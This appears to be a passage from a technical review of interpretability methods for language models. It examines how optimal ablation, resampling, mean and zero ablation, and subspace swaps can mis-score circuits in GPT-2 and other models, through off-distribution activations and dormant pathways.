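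The last test used 15 text classification datasets. Each prompt gave GPT-2-XL ten worked examples before the question, and in some prompts the examples had wrong labels. Earlier work had found that intermediate layers can be more accurate than the final output when the labels are wrong, possibly because later layers copy those labels. Li and Janson measured how much more accurate each lens was at its best layer than the final output. This gain was larger with the OCA lens than with the tuned lens on 12 of the 15 datasets when the labels were right and on 11 when they were wrong. The most striking difference was in classifying Wikipedia topics with correct labels, where the gain was 18.0 percentage points with the OCA lens and 2.9 with the tuned lens. The fitting used only the model's own final predictions as its target, so it can't have favoured answers more accurate than those predictions.

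## Off-distribution activations and when they mislead

Many objections to replacing activations with zeros, means or resampled values are based on the worry that this puts the network into a state it never reaches on its own, which researchers call off-distribution. The term covers unusual values, unusual combinations of values and unusual computation downstream, and an ablation can cause one of these without the others.

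### Values, combinations and computation

An unusual value is one that later parts of the model never receive from a given component, such as the mean of 5 when that component's output is always close to 2 or 12.

A resampled value avoids this problem but can still create an unusual combination of activations. For example, a head may normally promote "Nora", but not while the heads around it are processing a sentence about Mary and John. Ablating edges can also create unusual combinations, because a component may send its real output to one downstream component and a constant to another.

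Downstream computation is unusual if later components do something they never do on ordinary prompts. For example, a neuron that is always off on those prompts may switch on.

An unusual value always makes the combination unusual. An unusual combination doesn't always lead to unusual computation, but unusual computation requires one, because if all the inputs to the later components matched those on some ordinary prompt, the components would compute exactly what they do on that prompt.

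Replacing a component's value with one it normally takes can disrupt the network more than using a value it never takes. Suppose that components A and B always have the same output, 0 on half of the prompts and 4 on the other half. The network outputs B's value, and a later unit adds 10 to it if A and B differ by more than 3, which never happens in normal operation. If we resample A, its value is always normal, but on half of the runs it differs from B by 4, so the unit fires and the output is wrong by 10. If we instead set A to its mean, 2, it has a value it never normally takes, but it differs from B by only 2, so the unit stays off and the output is right.

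A natural state also doesn't guarantee a fair test. If we replaced every activation in the network with those from the sentence about Nora, the network's state would be on-distribution, but the model would answer "Nora" to a question about Mary.

### Why unusual combinations are nearly unavoidable

People who study the inputs of image classifiers face a similar problem, because blanking out a pixel produces an image unlike any in the training data. One remedy is to replace the pixel with a value that fits the surrounding pixels. Doing the same inside a network would remove very little information. Li and Janson point out that a neuron's value can usually be worked out almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so a value that fits the others is close to the original. In the example above, if B is 4, the only value that fits for A is 4.

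Li and Janson conclude that it often makes no sense to speak of an out-of-distribution problem for internal components, since nearly any replacement creates a combination of activations that never otherwise occurs. They think asking whether the replacement spoofs is more useful. This standard allows strange values that later components process like the original, but values from a different prompt can fail it by spoofing, even when the resulting state is entirely natural.

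The argument is convincing about combinations, but departures from normal activity are not all equal. Setting A to 2 and setting it to 1,000 both create combinations that never occur, but only the second activates the extra unit. Even if some departure is inevitable, researchers still have reason to ask how large it is and what effects it has.

Optimal ablation chooses the constant a\* only by its effect on the final predictions. Its objective has no term for how close a\* is to the component's normal outputs or for how normal the later computation is. The optimization starts from the mean and restricts where a head's constant can write. These choices set some limits, but neither keeps a constant within the range of values that the component produces. A constant can therefore push the network into an unusual computation and still get a low Δ, as long as the predictions match the model's.

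### Departures in common methods

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied how often interventions push activations outside their natural distribution. They started with a proof about coordinate patching, a small-scale form of resample ablation that replaces one number in an activation vector with the number at the same position in another natural vector.

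Suppose that the natural vectors fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre, even though each number is within its normal range. Grant and colleagues prove that some swaps will leave the natural region unless it is a box with sides parallel to the axes, where any value of one coordinate can occur with any value of the others. The proof supports Li and Janson's point, since resampling stays within the distribution only if the values don't constrain one another.

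Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common techniques shift activations from their natural distribution. The first technique adds the difference between the average activations of two classes. The second replaces activations with approximate reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation as a sum of a few features. The third, Boundless DAS, learns which directions in the activations represent a variable, then swaps the variable's value between prompts. For each technique, they calculated how far the distribution of natural activations would have to move to match the distribution of altered ones. All three distances were larger than the baseline from comparing natural activations with each other.

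These measurements cover techniques other than the ablation rules used to score circuits, so they don't show how far off-distribution zeros, means or fitted constants are. Of these techniques, Boundless DAS is the closest to optimal ablation, because it also fits an intervention to the behaviour the researcher wants to see. Grant and colleagues stress that going off-distribution doesn't by itself invalidate a method's conclusions.

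### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it doesn't change the computation that a claim is about. The simplest case is a change that doesn't affect the next layer's output. If the layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and v is a vector with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh for every input h. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 5 to 0.1 doesn't affect the answer, even if 0.1 never occurs alongside the other activations.

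A departure can be pernicious if it activates what they call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour under the intervention. They illustrate this with a small network that has four inputs, h₁ to h₄, and three hidden units. Negative results become zero:

- unit 1 = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2 = h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3 = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

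The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural examples. The intervention is meant to turn B into A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first example: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second example: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
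| B, first example: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second example: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B example, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B example, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the A examples: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both shifted inputs get a positive score, but the first does so only because of unit 3, which is off for every natural example. The second shifted input never occurs naturally either, but its hidden units have exactly the values they have for the first A example, so everything after them is normal. The intervention therefore causes unusual computation in the first case and only an unusual input in the second. We can't tell the two cases apart from the scores alone, which seem to confirm in both that the difference between the averages is what makes an input an A.

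Grant and colleagues add that moving a shifted input to the nearest mixture of natural A examples removes the effect. For both inputs, that mixture is the average in the last row, which scores zero.

In the same example, an optimizer looking for a constant input with a score of 0.5 could settle on (0, 1, 1, 0), a natural example, or on (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which depends on the hidden unit. The loss would be zero for both, so the optimizer couldn't distinguish between them.

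A departure may also have no effect on the tested prompts but change the behaviour in other contexts. In an extended version of the example, unit 3 and a signal from the context both contribute to a third class, C. After the shift, the first B example becomes a C once this signal exceeds 0.75, whereas no natural example does so until it exceeds 1.25. A test in which the signal stayed below 0.75 would miss this. Constants fitted and tested only on IOI sentences carry the same risk, but it matters only if researchers want to draw conclusions about other text.

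Grant and colleagues emphasize that whether off-distribution activations are harmful depends on the claim being made. If optimal ablation causes an unusual computation, that doesn't undermine a claim about what the model could do, but it could make the evidence worthless for a claim about what the model normally does. They concede that they have no general method for telling harmful cases from harmless ones.

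### Penalizing unnatural values

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues fit DAS with an added penalty that pulls each altered activation towards the average of natural activations that have the intended values of the variables. In an experiment with a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty kept altered activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy.

They also trained small networks on artificial data with ten classes. Fitting DAS with only a version of the penalty, instead of to the behaviour, reduced the distance from natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99% with either method. When they fitted the intervention on one group of classes and tested it on another, the penalty gave better results. Interventions that produced activations further from natural ones during fitting tended to transfer worse (R² = 0.73). This suggests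 that unnatural activations can be a sign of poor transfer even when accuracy on the original task is almost perfect, although the evidence comes from a very simple setting.

A similar penalty would be easy to add to optimal ablation. The natural target for a component that should carry no information about the prompt is its mean, so strengthening the penalty would move the result from optimal ablation toward mean ablation. Researchers could then see how much of the improvement over mean ablation survives as the constants approach the mean. The constants would no longer be guaranteed to give the lowest Δ. The penalty also wouldn't solve the problem of combinations, and Grant and colleagues warn that smaller departures make hidden pathways less likely but don't rule them out.

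### When the worse circuit gets the better score

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether replacement values lead researchers to choose the wrong circuit. Ablation changes the inputs to a circuit's components, which Geng and colleagues call context distortion. A circuit might then score well because it tolerates the replacements rather than because it does what the model does.

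They used 14 tasks. Four are tasks for which people had already found circuits in pretrained language models: IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and a task in which GPT-2 small completes acronyms. The other ten come from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers whose mechanisms are known. They altered each task's known circuit by replacing some of its components, from a single one up to 75% of them, with components from outside the circuit. This produced up to 180 altered circuits per task, all the same size, so differences in size can't explain differences in score.

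Each circuit got two scores:

- **Faithfulness:** the KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts, under resample, mean or zero ablation.
- **Behaviour:** how often the circuit gave the full model's answer on 100 other prompts, always under resampling. For Greater-Than, they instead counted how often the circuit chose a valid year.

A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score has the worse behaviour. The table shows the share of misranked pairs among the altered circuits for the four language-model tasks. The numbers in brackets are the average loss in behaviour, in percentage points, from choosing the wrong circuit in a misranked pair.

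| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On Greater-Than, choosing circuits by faithfulness under zero ablation was slightly worse than chance, and the mistakes were large. But zero ablation did better than mean ablation in comparisons between the original IOI circuit and its altered versions, where faithfulness picked the wrong circuit in 3.9% of pairs under zero ablation and 33.9% under mean ablation. Across all 14 tasks, the error rates for altered circuits were 3.7% under resample ablation, 8.3% under mean ablation and 33.0% under zero ablation. Scoring the circuits by logit difference reduced the rate for zero ablation to 18.6% but raised the rate for resample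 ablation to 6.1%.

Geng and colleagues then repeated the comparison with circuits from four automatic search methods. For the language-model tasks, misranking rates under resampling ranged from 13.2% for Edge-SP, which learns which edges to keep, to 24.4% for EAP-IG. For the four methods combined, the rate was 18.0% with resampling, 27.6% with means and 41.2% with zeros.

### How much the misrankings prove

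Some misranking would occur even without context distortion, because the two scores measure different things. Suppose the full model always gives the right name 90% probability and the wrong one 10%. One circuit always gives them 55% and 45%, so it always picks the model's answer, but its average divergence is about 0.29. Another matches the model exactly on nine prompts out of ten and gives 45% and 55% on the tenth, so it picks the model's answer only 90% of the time, but its average divergence is about 0.05. Geng and colleagues would count this pair as misranked, although the second circuit is arguably more faithful.

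Many of the misrankings among discovered circuits also involve small differences in performance. Under resampling, the median loss for the language-model tasks was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs lost five points or more. Geng and colleagues ran each test prompt with three sets of replacement values, so for a task with one answer per prompt, 0.67 points is a difference of two answers in 300. Circuits from the same search method often perform almost equally well, which makes them hard to rank. The range from 13.2% to 24.4% is therefore a poor measure of how often researchers would choose a clearly inferior circuit.

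Neither objection explains the rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than, because the circuits and their behaviour scores are the same in both cases and only the replacement values used for the faithfulness score differ. But the behaviour score relies on resampling. This gives resampling an advantage, since both of its scores come from the same kind of test, while scores from means and zeros are used to predict the result of a different one. Someone who thinks that resampling spoofs could also dispute which of two circuits is better. The standard can be harsh as well, since the Docstring circuit that people found by hand matches the model's answer only 34% of the time under resampling.

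The InterpBench results are more persuasive on this point because the original circuit is known to implement the mechanism. It matched the model at least 97% of the time on all ten tasks. Yet under zero ablation, an altered circuit with worse behaviour scored as more faithful than the original in up to 77.2% of comparisons, depending on the task. The highest rate on any task was 15.6% under mean ablation and 9.3% under resample ablation.

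### Restoring the intact signals

To test whether context distortion causes misrankings, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs of circuits that differed by at least 0.5 percentage points in behaviour and were misranked on both sets of prompts. Some pairs included the original circuit. They left the circuits unchanged and restored some of the excluded signals to the values the intact model computes on the same prompt. They grouped these signals by the component that receives them and tried random selections of 80%, 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the groups, with ten attempts at each level.

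For 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. These were 49 of the 50 pairs misranked under resampling, 23 of the 25 under mean ablation and 24 of the 25 under zero ablation. For 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough. The typical successful selection at that level restored 17 edges into a single component.

The result shows that small changes in the context can decide which circuit scores higher. The figure of 96 out of 100 makes the evidence that distortion caused the original mistakes look stronger than it is, because each pair had up to 50 attempts. If restoring signals simply reshuffled two similar scores, many attempts would reverse them by chance. Checking the same selection on new prompts guards against luck with particular prompts, but not against these chance reversals. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls.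 One useful control would apply the same search to correctly ranked pairs and count how many become misranked.

The restored signals also carry information about the current prompt, so they may have helped the better circuit by supplying information it lacked, and not only by making the activations around it more normal. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this and present restoration as a diagnostic, not as a new way to score circuits.

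### What this means for fitted constants

Geng and colleagues tested only resample, mean and zero ablation, so their rates are not direct evidence about optimal ablation. But their results support the motive for it, because if zeros or means can disturb a good circuit so much that a worse one ranks above it, there is reason to look for replacements that disturb circuits less. The 49 reversals under resampling also suggest that real activations from another prompt are not neutral replacements.

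But the same results show that a circuit's score depends partly on how well it works with its replacement values, and optimal ablation maximizes that fit. It also gives each circuit its own constants, so a good circuit can't score below a worse one merely because the mean suits it badly. However, the worse circuit also gets constants that suit it, and it may gain more from them because it has more faults to correct. Fitting could therefore remove some misrankings and create others, and the theory doesn't determine which effect is larger.

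Repeating the restoration experiment with fitted constants would help separate the two explanations for its result. Unlike the intact signals, a constant carries no information about the current prompt. If constants corrected the same misrankings, a lack of that information could not have caused them. But the constants might have corrected the ranking by changing how the circuits compute their answers, so the researcher would still need to check the activations inside the circuits.

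## Whether fitted constants can make an unused mechanism work

Optimal ablation may overstate how faithful a circuit is in three ways. The fitted constants may carry information about the task, even though they carry none about the prompt. Fitting thousands of them may amount to lightly fine-tuning the model. They may also activate a dormant mechanism, a path through the network that could produce the behaviour but that the model doesn't use on ordinary prompts. Any one of these could inflate a circuit's score without the others, so they need separate tests.

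### Facts about the task

Suppose a model continues a set of sentences with "he" or "she", is always certain of its answer, and answers "he" 90% of the time. If we ablate the whole network, fitted constants can make it assign "he" a probability of 90% on every prompt. Δ is then about 0.33, less than half of the 0.69 that an even split would give, even though no information from the prompt reaches the output. On a score that counts matching answers, a network that always answers "he" would get 90%.

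The definition of total ablation allows this because it rules out only information about the current prompt. Mean ablation also preserves facts that don't depend on the current prompt, but fitting can adjust how strongly the constant favors "he" to minimize the loss.

The most that constants can gain in this way is easy to calculate for an empty circuit, which makes the same prediction on every prompt. The fixed prediction with the lowest average KL divergence is the average of the full model's predictions over the task. No constants can do better than that, so researchers could report its KL divergence as a baseline next to a circuit's score. In the example, a circuit with a Δ of 0.10 removes about 86% of the loss of an even split, but only 69% of the loss that remains once the constants have supplied the base rate.

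There is less scope for this in IOI, because the names are random, so no single name is a good guess. Constants can still raise all names above other words. In Greater-Than, "99" is a valid end year for nearly every prompt and "10" for only a few, so constants that promote late years would help without any information about the start year. Whether this counts as inflation depends on how much of the behaviour the circuit is supposed to explain, as does the choice between zero and mean ablation.

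### Fitting as light fine-tuning

Li and Janson raise the concern that if the constants have too much freedom relative to the data, fitting them could resemble fine-tuning the model to do the task. They argue that optimal ablation strictly reduces the computation available to the model, since it only replaces signals with constants and adds no new way of transforming signals.

A constant can change how the circuit's nonlinear components process the real signals, though it can't compare two names or copy one of them. The 18,432 fitted numbers are few compared with GPT-2 small's 124 million parameters, but each constant acts on every prompt.

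To test the worry, Li and Janson built random circuits. They included each edge of GPT-2 small with the same probability, removed the edges that led nowhere, and kept only circuits with 400 to 500 edges for IOI or 200 to 300 for Greater-Than. They compared the average Δ of these circuits with the Δ of circuits from their search. The Z-score in the table is the gap between the two in standard deviations of the random circuits' Δ.

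| Task | Rule | Δ, random | Δ, optimized | Ratio | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Mean | 4.529 | 0.264 | 17.2 | −21.3 |
| IOI | Resample | 6.527 | 1.779 | 3.7 | −55.7 |
| IOI | Counterfactual | 4.264 | 0.191 | 22.3 | −82.4 |
| IOI | Optimal | 2.723 | 0.176 | 15.5 | −100.6 |
| Greater-Than | Mean | 1.010 | 0.033 | 30.6 | −49.3 |
| Greater-Than | Resample | 2.109 | 0.056 | 37.7 | −52.9 |
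| Greater-Than | Counterfactual | 1.785 | 0.021 | 85.0 | −64.8 |
| Greater-Than | Optimal | 0.900 | 0.029 | 31.0 | −80.8 |

Under optimal ablation, the random circuits do much worse than the optimized ones, with a Δ of 2.723 compared with 0.176. If the full model always put all its probability on one answer, these values would mean that the circuits typically give that answer a probability of about 7% and 84%, respectively. This rules out the crudest version of the fine-tuning claim, that constants can make almost any set of edges do the task.

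Fitted constants did help the random circuits, however. On IOI, Δ was 40% lower with fitted constants than with means for random circuits, and 33% lower for optimized ones. On Greater-Than, the reductions were 11% and 12%. The comparison is rough because the search found a different circuit for each replacement rule, but it suggests that fitting improves irrelevant circuits by about the same proportion as good ones. Part of the gain may come from reduced spoofing and part from facts about the task.

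Li and Janson find it surprising that optimal ablation has the most extreme Z-scores on both tasks. But it ranks third of four on both by the ratio of random to optimized loss. Its Z-scores are so large mainly because the losses of random circuits vary so little under it, with a standard deviation on IOI of 0.024, compared with 0.200 under mean ablation. Fitting the constants would produce this uniformity if most random circuits carry no useful information, because the best constants would then make them all produce nearly the same uninformed guess. Li and Janson caution that differences between Z-scores this large may not mean much.

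Li and Janson fitted the constants for only 200 batches to save computing time, which is a weakness in a test of whether long fitting can make an unused mechanism work. They report that the random circuits in a smaller sample didn't tend to improve much with further training, but they give no figures.

More importantly, random circuits don't test circuits selected together with their constants. A random circuit of 450 edges contains about 1.4% of the graph, so it includes any given path of three edges only a few times in a million. It would almost certainly miss a dormant mechanism, just as it misses the real one. The search, however, adjusts edges and constants at the same time and can keep any combination that works.

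A fairer control would optimize for an output that the model doesn't normally produce. On IOI, for instance, the search could select edges and constants that make GPT-2 small answer with the repeated name, "John", instead of "Mary". If this succeeded, a low Δ would be weak evidence that the intact model works the way the circuit does. Repeating the search with means instead of fitted constants would show how much of the success came from the constants and how much from the choice of edges.

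### How a constant could wake a dormant mechanism

In their discussion of limitations, Li and Janson say that optimal ablation "may elicit mechanisms that were not previously used for some subtask". They think this is most likely when several paths could lead to the same conclusion. But if the task is complex enough, they think a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms that could do it, because so much redundancy would waste computation.

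This argument applies poorly to indirect object identification (IOI), because GPT-2 small has backup heads for the task. A single dormant path is also enough to give a misleading result, and that path could have arisen by chance in the weights rather than as a backup learned in training.

Suppose a network receives a number x between 0 and 4, with an average of 2, and outputs the same number. Component A passes x to the output. Component U reads x and g, the output of component G, and adds max(0, x + g − 10) to the network's output. G outputs 0 on every prompt in the task, so U always adds 0.

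Now take a circuit that keeps only the path from the input through U to the output, and ablate A and G.

| Rule | Value for A | Value for G | Output of U | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Resample | x′ from another prompt | 0 | 0 | x′ |
| Optimal | 0 | 10 | x | x |

Optimal ablation gives this circuit a perfect score, although the intact model never uses U. The constants are the same for every prompt and add no computation, because U's weights already contained the function. The circuit would also score perfectly on new prompts from the same task. The intact model uses the path through A, which also scores perfectly when g is 0, so the score doesn't show which circuit the model uses.

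Keeping each constant within the range its component normally produces would prevent the problem here, since G never outputs 10. This wouldn't work in every case, because values that are each ordinary on their own can form an unusual combination. The example proves only that the failure is possible. Experiments are needed to tell whether it happens in language models, and the closest evidence comes from a different kind of intervention.

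### The subspace illusion

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction in a component's activations so that replacing the value along it with the value from another prompt changes the model's answer as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a swap can succeed by creating a path that the model doesn't otherwise use.

Their toy network turns a number x into three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. They call h₁ causally disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. They call h₂ dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0. More generally, a set of directions is dormant if swapping in values from other task prompts almost never changes the output, but some other value would change it substantially. G in the previous example is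 therefore dormant.

Suppose that we swap the value along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂:

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with the swap from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output changes from 1 to 5, just as it would if the swap had been made where the network stores its input. But h₃, which normally carries the signal, is still 1. The swap has taken the difference between the two inputs from h₁ and written half of it to h₂.

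Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. On IOI, certain heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the Name Movers in later layers use this signal. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 hidden values and only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden layer are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction for the signal in this block's hidden activations and another in the residual stream, where the signal should be.

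| What they swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| The trained direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

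A reduction of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. Swapping the whole MLP block slightly helped the model, yet swapping one direction inside it removed almost half of the preference for the right name. Removing the part of that direction that can't influence the output by itself eliminated most of this effect. In the residual stream, the effect mostly survived.

They reported the same phenomenon for factual recall and linked it to model editing. Earlier work had shown that changing a layer's weights can alter a fact even when the layer doesn't seem to store it. A dormant path would explain why such edits work.

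### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion". They consider what Makelov et al. call illusions to be facts about how networks represent information.

Their main technical objection is to the test that removes the disconnected part of a direction. In the toy network, h₃ carries the signal. But h₂ and h₃ both feed the output, and raising h₃ by 2 while lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so h₃ also has a disconnected part. Removing it leaves the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping from input 5 into input 1 along h₃ gives an output of 5, but swapping along the remaining direction gives only 1.8, so the test would classify the genuine direction as illusory.

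Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. They interpret the 4.2% rate of changed answers as a failure to find anything, since they routinely see far higher rates with DAS, such as about 85% in a study of the language model Alpaca. The logit difference can shrink a lot without changing the model's answer. For example, it falls by about half if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only produce one particular answer, and that it should have been trained on many examples and tested on others.

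The objection to the test is sound. Makelov and colleagues similarly acknowledge that the distinction between the genuine and illusory directions is artificial in the toy network, because a rotation of the hidden layer would exchange their roles. But they add that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components. The contrast between the whole MLP block and one direction inside it also doesn't depend on the disputed test. Several components usually contribute to one signal, so a shift of about half the logit difference from one of them is substantial even if it rarely changes the answer. However, the experiment doesn't show how often such paths mislead researchers in practice, because nobody knows which successful swaps used the model's own mechanism.

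### Pathways planted on purpose

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by adding dormant pathways to four models: GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and two sizes of Pythia (1.4B and 6.9B). Each pathway had 24 units that switch on only above a threshold, which Liu and Chen set higher than any value reached on the benchmark prompts. The models therefore behaved as before on those prompts, but an intervention could push a unit over its threshold. Liu and Chen switched the pathway off to see whether a successful intervention had depended on it.

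There were four kinds of pathway. One used new units that write directly to the residual stream. Another drove a single existing neuron outside its normal range, and a third did the same with 64 existing neurons. The fourth, called in-range, spread its effect over 128 neurons and kept each within its normal range, so only the combination was unusual.

The tasks were to choose a pronoun ("he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that") and to make a verb agree with its subject. Liu and Chen trained DAS directions in the altered models and counted the successful swaps in which the planted pathway supplied more than half the margin between the two answers. The ranges in the table cover the three kinds of pathway that are visible in individual units.

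| Model | Pronoun, visible | Agreement, visible | Pronoun, in-range | Agreement, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% | 17% | 7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% | 16% | 18% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% | 6% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% | 25% | 38% |

On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of successes relied mainly on a visible pathway. On agreement, the share was often much lower, and in GPT-2 small it was close to zero for two of the three kinds. Liu and Chen attribute this to the strong natural signal for agreement. Training finds the easier route, so a dormant pathway matters most where the model's own mechanism is hard to use.

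They also trained directions that could not use the model's main signal, excluding the 32 strongest directions of variation and the direction DAS had found in the unaltered model. In GPT-2 small, these restricted swaps still succeeded on 12% to 26% of pronoun examples when a visible pathway was available, and every success relied mainly on that pathway.

Two common measures of how far an altered activation is from natural ones failed to catch such cases. A useful measure should usually give a larger distance to a randomly chosen success that depended on the pathway than to a randomly chosen genuine success. These measures did so only 21% to 46% of the time on the pronoun task, which is worse than chance, and no more than 62% of the time on any task. Liu and Chen suggest this may be because a small, ordinary-looking change can be enough to trigger a pathway, whereas genuine successes often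 need larger changes. Two other measures did better in some settings but were unreliable.

Testing what happens downstream of the intervention worked better. This test restricts each later MLP neuron to the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, then measures how much of the answer's margin disappears. In the same kind of comparison, it ranked the pair correctly 82% to 100% of the time for visible pathways, but only 39% to 70% of the time for in-range pathways in the three larger models. Comparing combinations of neuron values with those on natural prompts helped in some of these cases, but not reliably.

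Liu and Chen then applied the test to the unmodified models. In GPT-2 small and both Pythia models, at most 0.8% of the successes of ordinary interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range, including 0.3% for DAS on IOI in GPT-2 small. In Pythia-6.9B, restricted swaps that excluded only the strongest direction of variation and the original DAS direction succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of these successes depended heavily on such neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of the successes of similarly restricted swaps on agreement did, although Liu and Chen call these only candidates for a wrong mechanism.

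The low rates are reassuring about neurons pushed outside their range, because the same criterion caught 80% to 94% of the successes that depended on visible planted pathways. But it caught at most 2.6% of those that depended on in-range pathways, so the rates provide almost no evidence about unusual combinations of ordinary values. Liu and Chen also made their pathways easy to trigger, so the high shares in the altered models don't show how common such pathways are in unaltered models.

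### From trained swaps to fitted constants

These experiments concern trained subspace swaps, and Liu and Chen didn't test optimal ablation. A swap brings in information from another prompt, and the toy illusion works by sending that information along a new route. A constant can't do this because it is the same for every prompt. In the toy network, setting h₂ to a constant would only shift every output by the same amount. A constant can activate a dormant mechanism only if the circuit already carries the relevant information and some nonlinear component, such as U, responds to that information differently once the constant is in place.

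Optimal ablation also has a harder target than a swap, which succeeds if it changes which of two answers the model prefers. The constants have to reproduce the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary on many prompts, and an accidental path is less likely to do that well. But optimal ablation also has more freedom. It can replace signals almost everywhere in the network, while a DAS direction alters one place, and Li and Janson's search also chooses the edges.

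Still, fitting constants to the outcome doesn't favour the mechanism the model normally uses. Checking that the constants are close to normal values wouldn't be enough, since a small change can trigger a pathway. Grant and colleagues suggest auditing which units an intervention switches on, and this would work for constants too. A researcher could run the circuit with its constants, restrict its neurons to the ranges they have in the intact model, and measure how much Δ rises. In the example with U, the normal range is just zero, so the restriction would switch U off and expose the false circuit. Running the same test with mean ablation would provide a comparison, since some neurons probably leave their normal range under any replacement rule.

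In GPT-2 small, Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the pronoun task with a penalty for unnatural activity downstream of the intervention. The share of successes that relied mainly on a visible pathway fell from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they excluded the model's main signal, the penalty reduced the number of successes, and at least 92% of those that remained still relied on the pathway.

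Fitted constants can score well on a circuit that contains the model's own mechanism by leaving that mechanism undisturbed, but if an essential part is missing, using a dormant path may be the only way to lower the loss. Such inflated scores are therefore most likely for circuits that a faithfulness test should reject. Random circuits can't reveal this inflation because they lack nearly everything. A better test would remove one essential group of heads from a good circuit, refit the constants, and check whether any recovery in Δ depends on neurons that are silent in the intact model.

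## Agreement with the model's mistakes

Another way to check whether fitted constants distort a circuit's behaviour is to look at prompts that the full model gets wrong. Any mechanism that solves the task will produce the right answers, so a particular wrong answer does more to distinguish one mechanism from another. Suppose GPT-2 small continues "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". A circuit that contains the cause of this mistake should repeat it, while a circuit that merely solves the task will answer "Sara".

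Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that tests of faithfulness shouldn't use correct answers supplied by people, because these reflect people's expectations about what a model ought to do. Li and Janson illustrate the point with a model that computes a nearly optimal solution and then adds noise, which changes its predictions without making them better or worse on average. A circuit that left out the noise would pass a test based on correct answers. Δ penalizes such a circuit, but the penalty can be too small to notice in practice.

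### Two rates of agreement

A circuit can agree with the model on nearly every prompt without reproducing any of the model's rare mistakes. Geng and colleagues report that the published IOI circuit gives the same answer as GPT-2 small 99.00% of the time, including prompts where the model is wrong. But the model is wrong on only about 0.9% of IOI prompts, so a circuit that always gave the right name would agree with it about 99.1% of the time.

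In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues therefore reported separate rates for prompts the full model answers correctly and prompts it gets wrong. Each rate measures how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model. On IOI the circuit chooses between the two names, so it reproduces an error by choosing the wrong one. On Docstring it chooses among 14 arguments, and it reproduces an error only if it picks the same wrong argument as the model.

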